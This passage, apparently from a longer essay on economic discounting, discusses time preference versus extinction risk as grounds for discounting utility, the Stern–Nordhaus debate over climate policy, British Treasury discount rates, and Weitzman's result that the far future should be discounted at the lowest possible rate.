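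Both premises can be challenged. Requiring consistency seems too strong when people change. Callender says that someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. He also doubts that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational, because the trader would have to know when that person will change their mind and at what price. Someone with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 breaks the exponential rule, which requires the third to be 0.25, but may never meet anyone who can profit from it. This reply also weakens Ahmed's argument against Parfit. Consistency is more convincing over short periods in which little changes, such as the night between setting an alarm and hearing it.

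Callender objects to invariance because dates obviously matter to people who age and die. Its defenders reply that they are talking about pure time preference, which excludes the effects of ageing and risk. But Callender thinks ageing is so closely tied to time that we could learn little about our own preferences from those of people in a world without ageing. He compares time with distance. People care how far they live from a rubbish dump because of the smell, and nobody looks for an additional, pure rate of spatial discounting.

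The comparison is useful, but it leaves the original question open. Over a month, ageing makes almost no difference to what most people can enjoy. If someone has no doubt that next month's utility will come, but still wants much more of it in exchange for utility today, neither ageing nor risk can explain much of the difference.

### Discounting for outcomes that a policy can't change

Mintz-Woo defends a positive discount rate for utility without claiming that later people matter less. Economic models that compare policies, such as ways of limiting climate change, leave out many possible events. He argues that modellers may discount for the probability of such an event if that probability does not depend on anything in the model and what follows the event is equally good whichever policy they choose.

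Extinction by an asteroid is an example, but a plague that kills part of the population isn't, because the harm it does could depend on population size, which the policy may have changed. The event doesn't have to be bad either. If everyone leaves for other planets, life may go very well, but efforts to limit climate change on Earth will no longer affect it.

For climate policy, Mintz-Woo tentatively adds up three rates to get a total of 0.12% a year. He puts extinction from causes other than climate change at 0.1% a year, or roughly one chance in ten per century. He adds 0.01% for humanity leaving Earth and 0.01% for it staying but becoming immune to the climate, perhaps by living under domes.

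Mintz-Woo's discount rate reflects beliefs about the probability of disruption rather than a time preference, and he says that he is discounting for something that correlates with time. If astronomers ruled out a dangerous asteroid, his rate would fall. It could also differ between two policies in the same year, because settling other planets might make a flood barrier useless while a medical discovery stayed useful. A society with a time preference would apply the same extra discount to both.

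John Broome would rather have modellers list the possible outcomes openly, with a probability and a value for each. Mintz-Woo accepts that this would be more transparent but says his method gives the same answer with less work. Modellers don't have to decide how bad extinction is, since its value is the same under every policy and cancels out. That advantage disappears if a policy changes the chance of extinction.

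Broome also objects that discounting makes an event's importance depend on when we judge it. People in Julius Caesar's time would have had to discount deaths in the World Wars heavily compared with deaths in Caesar's own wars, which seems absurd to us. Mintz-Woo replies that they didn't know what the future would bring, whereas we know that the World Wars happened. At a discount rate of 0.12% a year, they would have given each of those later deaths about 9% of the weight of a death in their own time, but full weight if they had known it would happen. Someone with a time preference can't give this reply, because they would discount the later deaths even if they knew about them.

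### Exponential discounting and a growing civilisation

Even a small constant rate eventually outweighs most kinds of growth. *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, an online essay by Phil Goetz, describes a hypothetical civilisation that spreads from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light. If the galaxy is a flat disc, the civilisation has reached about 120t² stars after t years. Goetz assumes that utility is proportional to the number of stars, and discounts it at a rate based on investment returns, so that its weight halves every ten years.

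The discounted utility of each year is then proportional to

t² × 2^(−t/10).

This rises for about 29 years and then falls towards zero. Only about 3% of the total comes after the first century, and about 0.01% after the second. (The essay mistakenly says that the first ten years provide 97% of the total, when 97% comes after them.) By this measure there is little reason to spread beyond one planet, or even to worry much about extinction in a few centuries.

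The result doesn't depend on the shape of the galaxy. As t grows, t², t³ or any higher power increases by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, while the discount takes off the same percentage. Only exponential growth could keep up, and the essay argues that the speed of light and a limit on how much utility each star can provide rule that out, unless there is a loophole in physics.

An agent with an exponential time preference has to accept this conclusion. It could fairly object that the essay bases its rate on money rather than utility, but a lower rate only delays the result. At 0.12% a year, about 88% of the total comes after the first thousand years, but only about 0.05% comes after the first ten thousand, even though the civilisation still has most of the galaxy to settle at that point. For the far future to matter, the agent's weights have to level off above zero, but then it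 can't satisfy both consistency and invariance.

The doubtful agent gets the same numbers only if it expects the danger to stay constant forever. That is hard to believe of a civilisation spread over millions of stars, because few disasters could destroy all of it at once. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 6.9% a year, the essay's discount rate, but halves every century. The chance of surviving then levels off at about 1 in 22,000. The agent therefore values a year in which the civilisation occupies all 100 billion stars as much as a guaranteed year with 4.5 million stars. That is nearly four times as many stars as the civilisation has after its first century.

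If the agent doesn't know the hazard rate, the far future can matter even more. With Sozou's prior, the chance of survival falls only as 1/(1 + kt), so the expected number of stars keeps growing until the galaxy is full. The agent then has the opposite problem, which the essay also mentions, that the distant future may outweigh everything that happens now.

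## What discount rate follows from the chance that society ends?

A government deciding whether to build a sea wall has to compare its cost now with the floods it would prevent in 2100. Officials do this with a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which an extra pound of consumption loses value to society as its date moves further off. Economists usually build the rate from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + h + θg

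Here h is the chance per year that society ends, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures, as before, how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. The rule is the growth condition from the annuity example, rearranged and applied to a whole society. The term θg reflects that an extra pound does less good to richer people. Only ρ and h discount utility itself.

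### Stern's one chance in ten

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change discounted utility at 0.1% a year. It argued that a positive rate is "relevant only to account for the exogenous possibility of extinction" (quoted in Nordhaus 2006, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*). Stern also assumed logarithmic utility, so θ is 1, and growth of 1.3% a year. Adding 0.1% to θ times the growth rate gives the total discount rate of 1.4% that *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) reports.

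A 0.1% chance of extinction each year implies a 9.5% chance within a century. That is a high estimate for causes unrelated to climate change, but it discounts the future very little, since utility a century from now keeps 90% of its weight.

The economist William Nordhaus used a much higher rate in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. According to Dasgupta (2006), Nordhaus discounted utility at 3% a year at first, falling to about 1% after 300 years. Nordhaus chose this rate to fit market interest rates and the amount people save. At a constant 3%, utility a century away keeps only 5% of its weight. Nobody could defend 3% as an extinction risk, because it would mean a 95% chance that humanity dies out within the century.

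### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus argued that Stern's call for deep, immediate emissions cuts depended on the low discount rate, and tested this by running DICE three times. Each run gives the best carbon price for 2005, the price at which cutting one more ton costs as much as the damage it avoids.

| Run | Discount rate on utility | θ | Carbon price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17.12 |
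| Stern's rate | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's rate, refitted to market data | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |

Stern's own figure was $311. The second run shows that the discount rate explains much of the gap. The third run is more surprising because it uses Stern's rate and still gives almost the same price as the first.

The Ramsey rule explains why. Suppose that capital earns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%. The rule then holds if θ is 1 and ρ + h is 3%, or if θ is 2.5 and ρ + h is zero. Both pairs of values fit the market data, much as both impatience and doubt fit the two agents' choices. With a high θ, a society that cares equally about all generations still does little for its descendants, because it expects them to be rich.

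Nordhaus's best-known example is a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce output by 0.01% forever, starting in 2200. He calculates that under Stern's assumptions it would be worth giving up 15% of a year's world consumption, or about $7 trillion, now to prevent this. He calls this completely absurd, because Stern expected consumption per person to grow from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200. People today would each pay over $1,000 so that people twelve times as rich could avoid losing about $9 a year.

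A simpler calculation, which leaves out population growth, shows what determines the result. With logarithmic utility, losing 0.01% of consumption hurts a rich person as much as a poor one, so growth doesn't reduce the loss. Society has an 82% chance of reaching 2200 and can then expect to last another 1,000 years. Preventing the wrinkle is therefore worth about 8% of a year's consumption. If θ is 2 instead of 1, the figure drops to about 0.05%, with the same extinction risk. If θ stays at 1 and the extinction risk is 0.01% a year rather than 0.1%, it rises to about 62%. Nordhaus complained that Stern had only "vaguely justified" the 0.1% figure, which matters a lot for very distant effects.

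Nordhaus also pointed out that a society which applied Stern's assumptions to everything would have to save far more. In the second run, the world's net savings rate almost doubles, which requires cutting current consumption by about 14%. Stern's supporters could apply the low rate only to climate policy, but Nordhaus thought it would then be more honest to set a limit on warming directly. He worried that military planners using a low discount rate might start a war now over a shift in the balance of power two centuries away.

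In Stern's defence, market rates show how living people trade with each other, and the unborn don't take part. The previous section's arguments for impartiality are about what we owe the unborn, so a high return on shares can't refute them. It also matters which market rate we use. Nordhaus's 5% is a return on capital, which includes compensation for risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) reports that British government bonds maturing in 10 to 40 years yielded only about 2% after inflation in June 2026. With Stern's growth rate and logarithmic utility, that yield would leave 0.7% for ρ + h, much closer to Stern's 0.1% than to Nordhaus's 3%.

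The objection about saving is harder to answer, because it concerns how much people today would have to save under Stern's assumptions. Someone who rejects time preference can avoid most of this objection by choosing a higher θ. But as the third run shows, the case for immediate deep cuts then has to rest on something other than a low discount rate, such as the danger of a catastrophe.

### What official rates include

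The British government is unusual in listing time preference and catastrophe separately. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026) set a discount rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for rising wealth. For effects on health and life, officials left out the wealth term and used 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

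If the 1% were an annual chance of extinction, Britain would have a 63% chance of disappearing within a century. HM Treasury meant something much broader, including natural disasters unconnected with the project and an allowance for most projects paying off best when the economy is doing well. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned to review the rate, say it also covered individual deaths and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, all in unspecified amounts.

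Some of these dangers, such as Ramsey's wars and earthquakes, should lower the discount rate instead of raising it, because they leave people alive but poorer. If there is a 1% chance that society ends next year, a unit of consumption promised for next year is worth 1% less. If there is instead a 1% chance that everyone survives but consumption halves, a guaranteed unit next year is worth 1% more, because with logarithmic utility an extra unit does twice as much good when consumption has halved.

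In their report of June 2026, Freeman and Groom therefore subtract half a percentage point for rare disasters. They also keep time preference at 0.5%, lower expected growth to 1.5% and raise θ to 1.25, which gives 1.875% after the subtraction. After comparing this with bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey of interested parties, they recommend 2% for risk-free benefits. For the average project they add 1%, making 3% in total, on the grounds that most public projects yield more when people are already well off. The Treasury had used the same 1% for catastrophic risk. The government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

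A project that pays off mainly in bad times should get the opposite adjustment. Freeman and Groom call such projects social insurance, and their examples are preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. They recommend discounting the benefits at 1.5% for the first 30 years and less after that. On their schedules, a social insurance benefit a century from now gets a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary benefit. This adjustment accounts only for the greater value of help in a disaster, not for what society gains if a project prevents society from ending.

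Experts still disagree about the 0.5% for time preference. Freeman and Groom treat zero and 0.5% as the plausible values, and say good evidence on what the public wants is scarce. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, told the review that the time preference rate should be zero. Respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey mostly wanted to keep deriving the discount rate from social welfare rather than market returns, and they strongly favoured lower rates for distant years.

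The February guidance handled the disagreement by requiring a second calculation, without pure time preference, for projects lasting more than 50 years. Officials had to explain the difference between the two results. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £51,000 today at the standard rates and £77,000 at the reduced ones. HM Treasury described the difference as an estimate of the wealth that time preference transfers from the future to the present. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and have officials show the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

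### When policy can change the hazard

Whether a given discount rate on utility comes from ρ or h doesn't affect the case for a sea wall, but it does affect the case for a policy that can make extinction less likely, for the same reason that only the doubtful agent would pay for the safety device.

Suppose society gets one unit of utility every year while it lasts, and discounts utility at a total rate of 1.5% a year. Its future is worth 1/0.015, or 66.7 units. Now suppose a policy permanently halves the annual chance that society ends.

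| Hazard's share of the 1.5% | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 66.7 | 69.0 | 3% |
| 1 point | 66.7 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.5 points | 66.7 | 133.3 | 100% |

The gains differ because the lower rows have more hazard to remove. A cut of a fixed size, such as 0.05 percentage points, would be worth 3% in every row. An official who knows only the total rate can therefore value a policy that removes a known amount of risk, but not one that halves the risk.

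Stern described extinction as "exogenous", meaning that climate policy doesn't affect the risk. Suppose it does, and that uncontrolled emissions raise the hazard from 0.1% to 0.12% a year. A society with no time preference would lose a sixth of the value of its future, while one with a 3% rate of time preference on top of the hazard would lose only 0.6%.

When the risk of extinction rises, it would be a serious mistake to change only the discount rate. If pollution causes one unit of damage every year, the total damage is worth 1,000 units at a discount rate of 0.1% but only 833 at 0.12%. An analyst who looked only at this damage would conclude that the higher risk of extinction had made pollution less harmful. The total is smaller because fewer people live to suffer the damage, so the analyst also has to count the lives that are lost.

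When safety is expensive, the hazard becomes something that society chooses. Take an invented society that starts with a hazard of 1% a year and can halve it for every 5% of its yearly utility that it gives up. If s is the share it gives up, the value of its future is

V = (1 − s)/(ρ + h(s)).

Society does best by giving up utility for safety until the last unit given up each year reduces the hazard by 1/V. With a time preference of 3%, it gives up about a tenth of its utility and faces a hazard of 0.26%, while with a time preference of 0.5%, it gives up just over a fifth and faces a hazard of 0.05%. A higher time preference therefore raises the total discount rate both directly and by making society less safe. Putting a fixed extinction risk into the Ramsey rule leaves out the second effect.

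With no time preference, this hypothetical society would give up 93% of its utility. Heath warned of such radical demands, and this one arises because the society can always buy more safety. A real society would probably still face some dangers however much it spent.

To put a value on safety, the government also has to decide how good life is compared with extinction, which Mintz-Woo's method did not require.

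### The value of one safer century

Policies that permanently reduce the hazard may be rare. Most spending on safety probably protects people for a limited time, and the value of that protection depends on the dangers that come later.

Let a century of civilisation be worth v, and suppose that each century carries the same chance q that society ends before the next one begins. With no time preference, the future is worth V = v + (1 − q)V, so V = v/q. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching the next century by fq. The gain is

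fq × v/q = fv.

If the risk that society ends is the same every century, the value of halving it for this century alone doesn't depend on how large it is. If the risk is 20% a century, halving it this century adds ten percentage points to the chance of having a future worth five centuries. If it is 1%, halving it adds half a point to the chance of having a future worth a hundred centuries. Both gains equal half a century. The size of a permanent risk is therefore no reason to think that reducing this century's share of it is especially valuable.

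The answer is very different if the risk is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in every later one. The future after this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk gains 100 centuries, which is 200 times the gain under a permanent 20% risk. The case for making safety the top priority therefore depends heavily on whether the risk will fall.

The online essay that Shulman discusses in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022) values future lives as much as present ones and discounts them only for the chance that they never happen. It argues that this chance will stay high because present threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and causing a catastrophe keeps getting easier. It concludes that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years and include another trillion people. If the risk of ending is the same every year,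 that implies a discount rate of about 0.012% a year, or 1.2% a century.

According to the essay, this makes reducing extinction risk less important relative to work on global health and poverty, and saving a life today also affects that person's descendants, an estimated 93 people on average. But with a trillion future people at stake, reducing the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million would still save a million lives on average, so the comparison depends on what each kind of work costs.

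The figure of 8,200 years is also sensitive to small doubts about the hazard. If we give the essay's hazard a 90% chance of being right, and give a 10% chance to a much safer future with a hazard of one in a million each year, the expected length of the future is about 107,000 years. Even a 0.8% chance of the safer future would roughly double the essay's estimate. The three reasons for expecting lasting danger are plausible, but they would have to make us almost certain of it for the estimate to hold.

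### Weitzman's lowest rate

Martin Weitzman generalised this point in a paper titled *Why the far-distant future should be discounted at its lowest possible rate*. Suppose that the hazard rate is either 0.1% or 1% a year, and that we consider the two equally likely. The weight on utility in year t is the average of the two survival probabilities,

D(t) = ½ exp(−0.001t) + ½ exp(−0.01t).

The table compares this with discounting at the average rate of 0.55%.

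| Year | Averaged weight | Discount rate at that date | Weight at a constant 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.23% | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.11% | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.10% | 0.004 |

By year 1,000 the averaged weight is 45 times the weight at the average rate. If the hazard is 1%, society is very unlikely to last that long, so in nearly all the futures where it does, the hazard is 0.1%. As in Sozou's model, the discount rate falls because the longer society survives, the more likely it is that the hazard is low.

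Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, give the general result that if each possible discount rate converges to a limit, the rate for the averaged discount function approaches the lowest of these limits. This holds for any nonzero probability of the lowest rate, though a low probability delays the approach and reduces the weights given to the future.

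The result is less useful if each possible discount function is itself a hyperbola. Suppose three functions of the form 1/(1 + kt) are equally likely, with k at 1%, 2% or 3%. Their yearly rates all fall to zero, so no single function dominates the average. Anchugina and colleagues prove that in the distant future the average behaves like a hyperbola whose k is the harmonic mean of the three, about 1.64%.

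Weitzman's argument is harder to apply to uncertain investment returns. Suppose that money will earn either 1% or 5% a year, with equal odds, and that a project will yield £1 million in 200 years. If we average the two present values, the 1% case dominates and the project is worth about £68,000 today. But if we ask how much we would have to invest now to end up with £1 million on average, the 5% case dominates and the answer is only £91. Anchugina and colleagues credit a 2010 reformulation by Christian Gollier and Weitzman with resolving the conflict between these methods.

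Survival probabilities don't cause the same problem, because expected utility already requires averaging them. The case for a falling discount rate is therefore simpler for extinction than for interest rates.

### Is a falling rate inconsistent?

By Halevy's result, a government whose discount rate falls over time won't later abandon its plans, contrary to what critics of falling rates say, if the rate falls only because the hazard is unknown and the government updates on society's survival. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year, surviving a century should raise the government's probability for the lower figure from 50% to 71%. The government should then use the table's rates from year 100 onward instead of starting again at year 0.

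Updating doesn't help if the different rates are different people's time preferences. Anchugina and colleagues note that a planner who adds up the utilities of people with different discount rates gets the same kind of average. They cite a 2015 paper on this case by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, subtitled "the necessity of time inconsistency". A hundred safe years would be evidence against a high hazard but not against impatience. If each generation contains the same mixture of patient and impatient people, a planner who averages their preferences afresh will change the plan.

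Gollier and Zeckhauser avoid this by letting the group divide its consumption. Impatient members take larger shares early and patient members take larger shares later, so the patient members gain influence over the group's discount rate as time passes. If each member discounts exponentially, no one later wants to renegotiate. This works for money or cake, but a stable climate is harder to divide because patient and impatient people share the same one.

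When governments use lower discount rates for more distant years, they do so mostly because growth is uncertain. Britain introduced such rates in 2003, and its February 2026 schedule falls from 3.5% to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75. Freeman and Groom re-estimated the decline using British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth could explain very little of it. The decline comes mainly from the possibility that growth will settle at a permanently lower level, and they recommend a drop of 0.75 percentage points over a century.

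Whether such a schedule is consistent depends on what officials do later. They are consistent if they reduce the rate because they learn that growth will be permanently low. But if they learn nothing new and still start again at the highest rate each time they appraise the same project, they will undervalue benefits that their predecessors had planned for. Freeman and Groom want the government to review the rate at least every five years. They advise against using a standard schedule for projects that last more than about 125 years, because small errors in the rate compound into very large ones.

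### Comparisons that don't need a discount rate

Some choices about the distant future do not depend on the discount rate. Suppose a one-off safety measure cuts the chance that society ends this year from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of reaching each later year rises by the same factor, 0.999/0.998, an increase of about 0.1%. If W is the present value of everything after this year, the measure adds about 0.1% of W.

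By comparison, a reform that makes every later year 0.2% better adds 0.2% of W, so it is twice as valuable. We can rank the two without knowing W, and therefore without knowing the later hazard rates or the rate of time preference. Stern, Nordhaus and someone with Sozou's prior would all rank them the same way, provided that W is positive and finite.

The discount rate doesn't affect the comparison if each policy changes the value of all later years by a constant proportion and leaves later hazards unchanged. Utility must also be set to zero at extinction, since otherwise making later years 0.2% better isn't equivalent to a 0.2% increase in the chance of reaching them. If the reform's benefits fade after 50 years, the discount rate matters. With a constant total rate of 3%, the first 50 years make up 78% of W, so the reform is still better than the safety measure. With a rate of 0.1%, they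 make up only 5%, and the safety measure is about ten times as valuable as the reform.
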